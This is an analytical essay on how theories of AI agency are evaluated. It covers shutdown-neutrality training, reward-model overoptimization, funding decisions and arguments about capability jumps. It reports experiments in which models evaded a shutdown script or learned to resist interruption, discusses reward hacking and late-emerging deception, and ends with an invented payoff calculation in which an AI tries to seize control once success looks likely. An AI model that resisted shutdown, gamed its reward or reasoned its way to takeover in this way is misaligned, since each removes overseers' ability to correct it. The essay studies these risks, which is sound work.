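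Theory had guided the choice of training method in one earlier case. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong identified some learning methods, such as Q-learning, that never reward an agent for avoiding interruption. When Orseau and other researchers tested two methods in a small grid in 2017, an agent trained with Q-learning allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C learned to resist it. The experiment was consistent with the 2016 result, which provided a usable constraint on the choice of algorithm. But this constraint rules out the whole family of methods that A2C belongs to. Thornley and colleagues also point out that an agent never rewarded in training for avoiding shutdown might still avoid it later. Their own reward function works with A2C.

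The evidence that theory has influenced how people test AI systems is weaker. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, cites the 2015 paper and several of Thornley's. These citations don't show that the theorems changed the test, because anyone worried about shutdown could have thought of testing for it.

### What neutrality costs

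Thorstad argues that POST training makes agents much less capable than the scores suggest. Usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 9. An agent that picks the length at random, with equal chances, and then collects every coin averages 5, while an agent that always picks the long run and does the same gets 9. Both have a usefulness of 1. If the long run offered 99 coins, the averages would be 50 and 99. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

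Cullen and colleagues had conceded that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that scored well on total coins would have to delay its own shutdown every time, which is the behaviour they want to prevent. Some of the loss that Thorstad describes is therefore a direct result of preventing that behaviour. How much usefulness is lost in practice depends on how often an agent could do legitimate good by extending its own operation, which can't be measured in a grid with a delay button.

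Whether such training is worth its drawbacks also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. In the most thorough experiment that Thorstad discusses, thirteen models worked on a list of mathematics problems and received a warning partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In another study, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

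These results matter for the design standard because a theory has to improve on what people would have done without it. For the models in those studies, a clearly worded instruction achieved most of the desired effect. But Thornley's proposal is for agents with goals their designers did not intend, which might interpret the instruction correctly and still not follow it. Tests on models that are mostly disposed to follow instructions can't settle which method is better for such agents.

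Thorstad doubts that the theorems give people much reason to expect such agents. His dog would rather eat something than not, but prefers to drop it once told to. Likewise, an AI that cares about what people want might prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once somebody asks. Or it might take the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Only the first kind of AI violates Thornley's condition that tampering with the shutdown button doesn't matter in itself. Thornley argues that designers will find it hard to make an AI do everything they want. Thorstad thinks that is much weaker than the claim that the AI will ignore an urgent request to stop before it causes a catastrophe.

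Thorstad raises a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár. They assume, roughly, that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to ideal behaviour in the situations the agent has met. If such a function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of its rewards gives another that favours staying on, and the more places the agent can go, the more of these swaps there are. So shutdown looks unlikely. Thorstad says that, by the same reasoning, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to leave it alone. He rejects the assumption because trained networks do generalize from familiar cases to similar ones.

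Both objections are good reasons to doubt the theorems as forecasts, but they are weaker reasons to reject POST as a precaution. An engineer can guard against a failure without believing it is likely, provided the safeguard has only small drawbacks. Nobody knows how large POST's drawbacks are outside toy settings.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is behind Kosoy's account of why powerful optimizers are dangerous. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this can happen into four kinds:

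- Regressional: the measure is partly noise, so whoever scores highest was probably also lucky.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Drinking more water is good for a thirsty person, but ten litres at once can kill.
- Causal: the measure goes with the goal but doesn't bring it about. Holding a thermometer over a candle raises the reading and leaves the room cold.
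- Adversarial: somebody else games the measure, as when a school teaches only what is in the test.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimized too hard against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the small ones and checked the results with the large one. The large model's rating rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's rating kept rising.

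They fitted a formula to the true score R for each of two methods. One is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

d measures how far optimization has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α represents the benefit of optimizing, and β represents how quickly that benefit declines. Both depend on the size of the small reward model.

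For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If n is 1,000, the divergence is 5.91, and d, its square root, is 2.43. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 1.25. The score is 0.99 for 16 answers and 1.16 for 60,000, so a developer who generated 60,000 answers would use sixty times as much compute as for 1,000 and get a worse result. The true score is highest when d is α/(2β), which is 2.5 in this example.

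The 2018 taxonomy does not appear to have shaped the design of the experiment by Gao and his colleagues. They used it to interpret their results, and they got their formulas by fitting curves to measurements. People also had a practical reason to run the experiment without the taxonomy, because researchers at OpenAI had reported in 2020 that summaries get worse when a model optimizes too hard for a learned reward.

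The taxonomy did help with the interpretation. Suppose the measure is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average then has an expected true value 2 above average, and one that scores 8 above has an expected true value 4 above. The expected true value rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Someone who thought of Goodhart's law only as bad luck in selection would therefore have missed that the fall Gao and his colleagues observed needs another explanation, such as the extremal kind.

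Later work changed the practical advice more than the taxonomy did. One group found in 2023 that scoring answers with several reward models and using the lowest score greatly reduces the problem. Another found in 2024 that similar declines occur in methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The usual precaution is to penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough. The language model can then earn a huge reward by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model wildly overrates, while remaining no more useful than before. Engineers can check for this risk by measuring the tails. Kwa and colleagues did so for some public reward models, and the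 tails appeared to be light.

### Provable guarantees

Kosoy's programme explicitly aims to guide the design of AI systems. The result she most wants is a practical algorithm with a proof that it is aligned. Such a proof usually takes the form of a regret bound, which limits how far the agent's expected reward can fall short of the best possible in every environment in a specified class, including environments the agent has never seen.

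Most bounds of this kind assume either that the agent can start again or that its environment has no traps, meaning mistakes from which it can't recover. Neither assumption is reasonable for a machine that could do irreversible harm. An agent can't learn to avoid a trap by falling into it. In 2019, Kosoy proved a bound without either assumption by letting the agent hand some decisions to an adviser, such as a human, who knows how to avoid the traps. The agent's average regret shrinks towards zero as it gives more weight to the distant future, and it needs to consult the adviser only occasionally.

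This bound covers every environment in the class, so no amount of testing could establish it. But it holds only under demanding conditions. The true environment has to be among the hypotheses the agent considers, the proof allows only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the adviser must reliably avoid the traps. The bound also concerns reward, so it protects people only if the reward represents what they want. Much of Kosoy's later work is about that problem and about agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world.

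The programme was still far from practice in 2025. That year Kosoy published bounds on how many mistakes a learner makes when it may give several answers at once, a result in basic learning theory. No engineer can list a large language model's hypotheses or check that one of them correctly describes the real world. Kosoy's fallback is to prove something about an impractical algorithm and argue that a practical one resembles it, which is closer to what people can do now.

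The theorem about POST training guarantees that a policy with the highest possible reward is perfectly neutral, but the networks in the experiments did not find such a policy, and they scored about 0.75 on new grids. To guarantee anything about those networks, a theorem would also have to limit how far training can fall short of the best policy and how much worse the result can be on new grids.

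## Which standard researchers and funders apply in practice

Guarantees about trained networks are a distant goal for most theorists of agency, so they need another way to judge their progress. The table compares several groups' stated goals with what they accept as progress in the meantime. It includes Resolution, a large nonprofit that alignment researchers started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduced its agent theory group, whose members include Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat.

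| Name | Stated aim | Accepted evidence of progress | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, before its change of strategy | Less confusion about agency, so that developers can later align advanced AI | Concepts that let other people avoid the old mistakes | 2018 |
| Dovetail (Altair) | A theory of agents that makes testable predictions | Definitions and proofs, for now | 2025 |
| Wentworth | A theory of agents that predicts as statistical mechanics does | Theorems about when different minds can share concepts | 2020–2025 |
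| Simplex | An account of what trained networks represent | A pattern worked out in advance and then found in a network | 2024 |
| Timaeus | A mathematical theory of learning, applied to alignment | Uses of the theory on networks with billions of parameters | 2026 |
| Resolution | Good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect it to be safe | Proofs and experiments that check each other, or clear obstacles | 2026 |
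| Resolution's agent theorists, according to Gillen | New theory for understanding minds | More precise questions about how a superintelligence will behave | 2026 |
| AI companies' safety teams, according to Resolution | Aligned behaviour from the companies' models | Mostly experiments on those models | 2026 |

Nearly everyone in the table hopes their work will eventually help people predict or build AI systems. They differ more in how long they will work without a result about a trained system. Simplex, which Shai co-founded, looks for such results at every stage, as he and his colleagues did with the fractal of beliefs. Timaeus works in a similar way with singular learning theory, the mathematics of learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Altair is prepared to work for years without a result about a trained system.

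The comparison is a little unfair to Altair, who is still looking for definitions of agency. Simplex and Timaeus started from mathematics that others had already developed for prediction and learning, which are easier to define than agency.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

Funders have to judge a theory before it is finished. In 2016, Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged a fairly extensive review of five papers and results from the previous two years. MIRI picked them as its best, and all five belonged to the Agent Foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how good the technical work was and whether this approach to AI safety was worth pursuing, given the alternatives.

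According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), Open Philanthropy's technical advisors thought MIRI's research agenda could do little to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research. They also agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, because it thought the research might improve and it gave MIRI credit for describing the problem of aligning an AI's values early on.

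The next year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3,750,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that the first grant had been small partly because the funder had trouble judging the technical quality of the work, and that an outside opinion had since helped. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder on a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It added that it would not generally make a grant like this to a lab for that sort of reason.

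Nobody had used logical induction to predict what a network would do or to build a better one. The funder changed its mind because of one expert's opinion of a piece of mathematics, and that kind of evidence is much closer to the clarity standard than to either usefulness standard. A funder who consults enough people will probably find somebody who is enthusiastic even about mediocre work, so the review would be stronger evidence if several such experts had independently agreed.

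Dewey, who worked for the same funder, published his low estimates of HRAD's usefulness in the same year. His doubts are compatible with the larger grant, since someone may think a research programme will probably achieve nothing and still want it to exist because it could matter a lot and few others are trying anything like it.

Open Philanthropy (2019) gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. Like the 2017 grant, this was general support, which MIRI could spend on workshops, internships and other research as well as on agent theory. Since 2017 MIRI had been putting most of its effort into a new, more engineering-heavy programme, so the size of these grants is a poor measure of what the funder thought of the theory.

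### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI dropped its engineering-heavy programme first. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI kept supporting its agent theorists on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan.

MIRI settled on public communication and policy. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that people would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. It said it was still supporting various technical research programmes.

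Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they grew more pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. They also called the team's work "stellar".

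The separation was hard on the theorists. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) reports that the decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had used up much of his research time that year, and that he had not yet secured funding. Supporters set up an organization to fund several former team members, but it raised relatively little.

One person at MIRI dissented from the new strategy before any of this happened. They thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and wanted it to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, with arguments grounded in experiments where possible. MIRI would then have continued its theoretical work but judged it by a new standard, whether regulators could use it.

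### Whether stopping counts against a theory

The leaders of a research programme can stop it without having learned that the theory's concepts are wrong. Suppose they think the work needs 30 more years and that they have 40. If they come to believe they have only 10, they have a good reason to stop, even though their opinion of the theory hasn't changed. Or suppose they expected the work to take 10 years, and after 10 years they think it will take 30 more. If they stop then, their decision is evidence that the theory is harder to find than they expected.

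MIRI's decision has some of each. In a forum discussion before the team left, a MIRI employee explained that Soares and Yudkowsky thought the research had produced some results, but too slowly to make the difference between survival and extinction, given how soon they expected AGI. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in the autumn of 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

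Nine years from 2023 is 2032, which is within the 20-year period that Open Philanthropy's advisors specified in 2016. By 2024, deep learning was also the obvious route to advanced AI. MIRI's leaders had therefore come to accept roughly the condition under which the advisors expected agent theory to be useless, and they drew roughly the same conclusion. This suggests that some of the original disagreement was about when and how advanced AI would arrive. The advisors may have had other reasons for their view, though. Someone who thinks a theory won't fit neural networks would not fund it, however much time was left before advanced AI arrived.

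The decision is also consistent with the deconfusion argument. If people have to become less confused about agency first and there isn't enough time for that, it is natural to ask for more time, as MIRI now does.

It is less clear why someone who wants more time for alignment research would stop supporting this kind of research. When MIRI (2024) posted the announcement on LessWrong, one reader objected that the point of a pause is to use it, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems it believes people must solve. Another had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with it. But after talking to the team, he concluded that the theorists would be better off in an organization that believed in their work.

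A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including work that would be useful only if there were a pause. But the employee said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee personally thought it was good that the work existed.

That reply makes the decision harder to explain by lack of time alone, since agent foundations would then be an obvious candidate for a long pause. MIRI's leaders probably also had some doubts about the programme itself, perhaps about its rate of progress or whether it was the best way to get the understanding they wanted. But they published nothing identifying a result that failed or a concept that turned out to be confused.

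People at MIRI also disagree about how well the programme did. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, speaking personally, that the Agent Foundations team had been a success and that its ideas had become foundational. The employee was applying the clarity standard, and could be right even if Soares and Yudkowsky were also right that the work would come too late to be useful.

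Gillen agrees with MIRI's leaders about the time available but has made the opposite choice by continuing his team's research. He thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if somebody builds superintelligence soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it is generally more important. But he also sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will require.

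### Resolution's mixture of standards

Resolution's founders came mainly from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped establish the standard method of training language models on human preferences. He has also worked on the theory of debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. Resolution wants to understand when good behaviour that researchers observe in training and tests will carry over to situations they can't control.

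The founders have great faith in theory, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But they admit that their theories will cover only toy cases, so an experiment could always add something to a formal proof. They want to use theory and experiment as two different filters, since one may catch a mistake that the other misses. This is especially important to them because they plan to hand much of the research to AI systems, which can produce a lot of convincing work that leads nowhere.

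Debate shows why they want both kinds of expertise. A theorist might prove that two AI systems that argue as well as possible will end up giving safe answers. That result is useless if ordinary training never gets the systems to argue that well, and only someone who understands how networks learn can say whether it will. The POST experiments had the same problem on a small scale.

The founders don't expect to prove that training a neural network will converge on safe behaviour. They hope to prove that it will under certain assumptions about training, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. This is a version of the design standard in which the theorem's assumptions give engineers a target.

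They apply that standard to existing organizations too. In their view, none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They list agent foundations among their areas of interest, and expect that some of the deep ideas in such long-term programmes can be applied "more prosaically" on top of language models.

Gillen's account of the agent foundations team is different. He recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of the team's motives, and the team's first projects are about concepts (building on condensation), trust, and the foundations of game theory. Like Demski and Garrabrant, he wants curiosity to be part of the motivation for the research, but its eventual purpose is practical. He wants AI engineers to be able to reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them, as engineers in most fields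 can.

He also said he had worried about joining Resolution because automating alignment research might make AI more capable. He added that his team did not necessarily endorse everything else at Resolution. The team and Resolution agree about the final aim, but Resolution's founders would like some of the ideas to be useful within a few years, and he does not promise that.

Resolution applies another standard, which is whether philosophical work makes a concept precise enough to guide what people train for, what they test and how they score the results. Its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, describes projects on concepts such as honesty and deference. A researcher might distinguish several senses of "honesty", find out which one a model has learned, and decide which one developers should train it to follow. People can judge this kind of clarification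 by the experiment it leads to, within months rather than decades.

Resolution, unlike MIRI after 2018, plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether the work could be dangerous. That should give outside critics more opportunity to correct its theorists.

### What current funders pay for

Resolution's only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) covered the announcement in July, a month after Resolution began. The $160 million is more than forty times the 2017 grant to MIRI, but it has to pay for many kinds of research besides agent theory. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever and says the funder wants to give generously when it believes in a team.

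According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. Neither condition involves a scientific result. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, which was too little time for anyone to test a new theory of agency. Coefficient Giving evidently based its decision on the people and the plan, and it decided much faster than in 2016, when it had experts review five papers.

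Resolution describes its research as a collection of bets that could all fail, but any one of which would help if it succeeded. This can justify funding a project that will probably fail. With ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

But the bets aren't independent, because they all depend on how much time is left. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before any of them can finish, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance of success. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. A funder who wants a more reliable collection should include some work that can produce results quickly and some, such as agent theory, that would still be worth having after a long delay.

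The British government supports a wider range of people through the Alignment Project, which UK AISI set up and Irving's team ran. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and put the total funding at £27 million. The project's stated purpose is the practical one of supporting research on how to build and deploy AI that follows people's intentions, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. But UK AISI also worries that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones, and theorists often give the same reason for their work. An applicant with a purely mathematical proposal could therefore plausibly argue that it serves the project's purpose.

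The AI company OpenAI is one of the project's backers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it promised the project $7.5 million, partly to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. OpenAI apparently thinks such work is worth having even if its own staff concentrate on other things.

### Researchers who fit neither camp

Resolution, which competes with AI companies for researchers, complains that most safety research at those companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that the companies' methods work without giving much insight into when they will fail. This may be a fair description of most of their work, but the companies also do some theoretical research.

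Google DeepMind is the best example of a company that employs both people who do agent theory and people who doubt that it will reach real systems. Shah, one of the main critics of HRAD, has helped to lead the company's safety research. Richens and his colleagues there proved their theorem about world models, and Krakovna and Kramár, who also work there, proved theirs about shutdown.

At Anthropic the influence of theory is less direct. Several researchers there worked with Hägele to measure the incoherence of models' errors. Their study is entirely experimental, but its question goes back to theorists who described advanced AI as an optimizer with a goal, long before there were language models to measure. That concept was useful for deciding what to measure.

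Some theorists, by contrast, do test their ideas. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell write code for simple empirical tests, and by mid-2026 AI tools had made this much faster. Wentworth found the same tools almost always useless for developing new theory, though he was still trying the latest models. If he is right, automation will for a while make theories of agency easier to test than to invent. That would be a problem for Resolution's plan to speed up both, and it would weaken one excuse for leaving a theory untested.

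Ngo has changed his position more than anyone else in this debate. He once criticized realism about rationality but came to accept something close to it. In 2026, he accepted an offer from Resolution to do research on agent foundations. He said that his work had been leading him to much more foundational questions than he had expected, and that he respected Resolution for taking seriously the idea that people can discover deep, principled theories of intelligence.

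Ngo never took up the post. He says Resolution withdrew the offer because its leaders feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence of what they thought about agent theory or his approach to it.

Ngo changed his mind about whether there is a precise theory to find, but he didn't need to change his standard to do so. In 2021 he demanded predictions from Yudkowsky, and his present view fits well with that demand because he expects evidence about economies and governments to bear on the theory.

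## Whether the right standard depends on expected jumps in capability

Ngo hopes that evidence about economies and governments will carry over to AI. People who expect a capability jump worry that even evidence about AI at one level of ability may be useless at the next, and some of them conclude that a theory's record on present systems matters little. Their argument has four steps:

1. Tests on present systems justify trust in later systems only if the later ones resemble them in the ways that matter.
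2. A jump would break the resemblance.
3. The first serious failure after a jump might be irreversible, so nobody could learn from it.
4. People should therefore judge a theory by whether the reasons for believing it would survive a jump.

### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argued for the second step. Soares expects some AI to eventually become very good at subjects far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, without needing to practise its most skilled feats. He calls this change the sharp left turn and predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to the new situations but its good behaviour won't.

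His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Someone who had watched the apes for thousands of generations would have seen behaviour that fitted the "goal" of reproduction and had no warning of the change.

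Soares attributes the difference to what training rewards. Nearly every task rewards accurate thinking, so different kinds of training all push a system towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want. He imagines a company that trains an AI to follow instructions in video games, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The AI passes every test, and the company decides that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the AI still judges situations well but resists being shut down, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

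Soares does not think the turn requires an AI to improve itself, since humans outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains. He also expects AI systems to do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, which would give people a false sense of security. He accepted that this makes his view awkward to test. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a left turn. But he could not say which levels and only hoped to recognize them, which leaves his prediction too vague to be proved wrong.

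One reader of his essay pointed out that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between training an AI and evolution, so the analogy can't show which proposals will fail. The same reader asked why AI systems should start pursuing goals coherently at about the time they become superhuman scientists. A deep theory can be right about how two things are connected without showing which will come first. For example, before the industrial revolution, somebody could have argued that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion is false because it takes so much energy to make a little matter.

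### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued for the third step, also in 2022. He agreed that people can learn a great deal from weak systems, but he said that at some level of ability a misaligned system could kill everyone, so people's methods have to work the first time anyone operates a system at that level. He thought people would solve the problem within a century if they had unlimited retries.

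He also argued that some problems can't show up early. For example, an AI can't behave well in order to deceive its developers until it is fairly capable. If deception appears at a typical point, about half of the other problems will first appear even later. Researchers could try to produce the late problems early in a laboratory, but only the ones they had foreseen.

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what knowledge would be good enough. Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that really work. He expected that people without this textbook would use clever methods that work on systems below human level but fail on a superintelligence. So he was asking for robust engineering knowledge, which requires more than clear concepts but not necessarily proofs. Soares has also called it silly to seek provable guarantees of safety.

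Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines the two arguments. Its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 10*, defines the task as reliably getting useful work from a superintelligence without a catastrophe. The book divides AI development into a Before, when the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and an After, when it would succeed if it tried. Developers must align the AI Before in a way that still holds After.

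In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a reader quoted a passage from the book's online material that compares this to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he'd do with an army. Researchers could in principle read an AI's mind and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would depend on a theory of cognition that nobody had tested under those conditions.

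According to the same passage, engineers such as the designers of space probes do sometimes succeed the first time in an environment they couldn't test, when they have robust tools and "strong predictive theories". Probe designers rely on mechanics that astronomers and engineers have checked many thousands of times elsewhere, so only the application is new. By that comparison, a theory of agency that is supposed to work on the first critical try should have an unusually good record of predictions, and a theory with no record should worry people who expect a jump more than it worries others.

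### The case for gradual progress

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argued that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures and could also study deception by AI systems in advance.

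Christiano also saw no reason to expect a drastic change between the systems people test and the ones that matter. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't have to rely on aligning it once while it is weak. He expected that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, earlier ones will have done only slightly less impressive things, because training selects against systems that hide their abilities. He preferred animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy for training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness all along would quite likely be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond that range.

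Christiano doubted that there would be a jump in capability, but he still thought AI would take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to transforming the world, with a real chance that it would take only months. He also agreed that companies can build profitable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it. He wrote that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, which is a substantial concession to the theorists. But he thought Yudkowsky's reasoning about how trained systems generalize was too loose to support conclusions several steps away, which is much like Shah's complaint about imprecise theories.

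In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) made gradual progress an explicit assumption of Google DeepMind's safety plan. This assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is that general capabilities won't make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can be. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings the same improvement, and automation raises the pace from one doubling a year to one a month. Progress is then twelve times as fast, but it passes through the same stages, and researchers can test their methods at each one if they work fast enough.

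If approximate continuity holds, researchers can find their mistaken assumptions by testing as capabilities improve, and their methods need only be good enough for the next several stages. Shah and colleagues think some major unforeseen problem would be very likely if a single step led from chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete. So they accept the first two steps of the argument from jumps but disagree with Soares about whether a jump will happen. They also leave new risks from superintelligence to future work, so their plan postpones the hardest case.

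The length of the intermediate stages also matters. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that in the best case only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years, and that one of them would have to prevent a disaster in that time. Soares suggested that a main disagreement was whether there will be a "longish regime" in which people can study AI systems before they become frightening. A reader of *The Problem*, an essay that gives MIRI's case, objected that three years of work on nearly human-level systems would greatly complicate the question of whether AI will take over. Lawfare's review of the book listed what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves unsettled.

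### What measurements of progress show

One widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave these values:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
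| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

In METR's January data, horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (a factor of 3.6 per year), but every 89 days since 2024 (a factor of 17 per year). METR corrected its method in March, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months (a factor of about 7 per year) for a stricter version of the measure, in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

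An alignment researcher defending *A non-review*'s criticism of the book used this graph to argue that progress would be continuous. The researcher described it as roughly a quadrupling every year and expected AI to match one top hacker, then a hacking team, then a leading state, with time to learn between the stages. The later figures suggest shorter gaps than the researcher expected. They still fit approximate continuity, which allows for acceleration, but they don't test it properly, because Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to its inputs, while METR's graph plots it against time.

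The measure also stops working for the most capable models, where it would be most informative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a later model raised the time horizon from 20 hours to 500, for example, these tasks might not distinguish that jump from continued progress on the old trend.

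Smooth progress so far is weak evidence about what happens once AI systems do research by themselves. One reader of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expected gradual improvement up to that point, because hardware and investment grow slowly, and then a jump to superintelligence within months, because machines think faster than people. Since these expectations rest on different reasons, another year of smooth progress should not make someone who holds both less confident in the later jump.

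Christiano had modelled progress as a hyperbola, a smooth curve that approaches infinity at a definite date because its rate of growth is proportional to the square of its current level. The reviewer, who does theoretical work on alignment, suggested that progress might follow the higher of two such curves, one for AI that helps research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself.

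In an invented example, the old method's ability after y years is 20/(20 − y) and the new method's is 2/(11 − y). At the start, the old method is at level 1 and the new one at 0.18, so hardly anyone uses the new one. After ten years both are at 2. The level of ability does not jump then, but its growth rate rises from 0.2 to 2 a year, and the curve now reaches infinity in one year instead of ten. Someone who plotted only the best score each year would have had no warning of this change.

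### Why smooth scores are not enough

Even perfectly smooth progress in capability would not show that alignment carries over smoothly. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticizes the book for assuming a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. A defender of the book replied that a continuous transition between the two doesn't remove the need to generalize from one to the other. Task scores measure what a system can do, whereas the book's argument is about what it will do when it has an option it never had before.

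An invented example supports the reply. Suppose an AI values taking control at 10, trying and failing at 0, and continuing to cooperate at 6. It does better by trying to take control only if its chance of success is above 60%. If that chance is 5% for the first generation of the system and rises by 10 percentage points with each new one, the first six generations cooperate. The seventh, with a chance of 65%, tries to take control, even though its ability rose no faster than before and its goals stayed the same.

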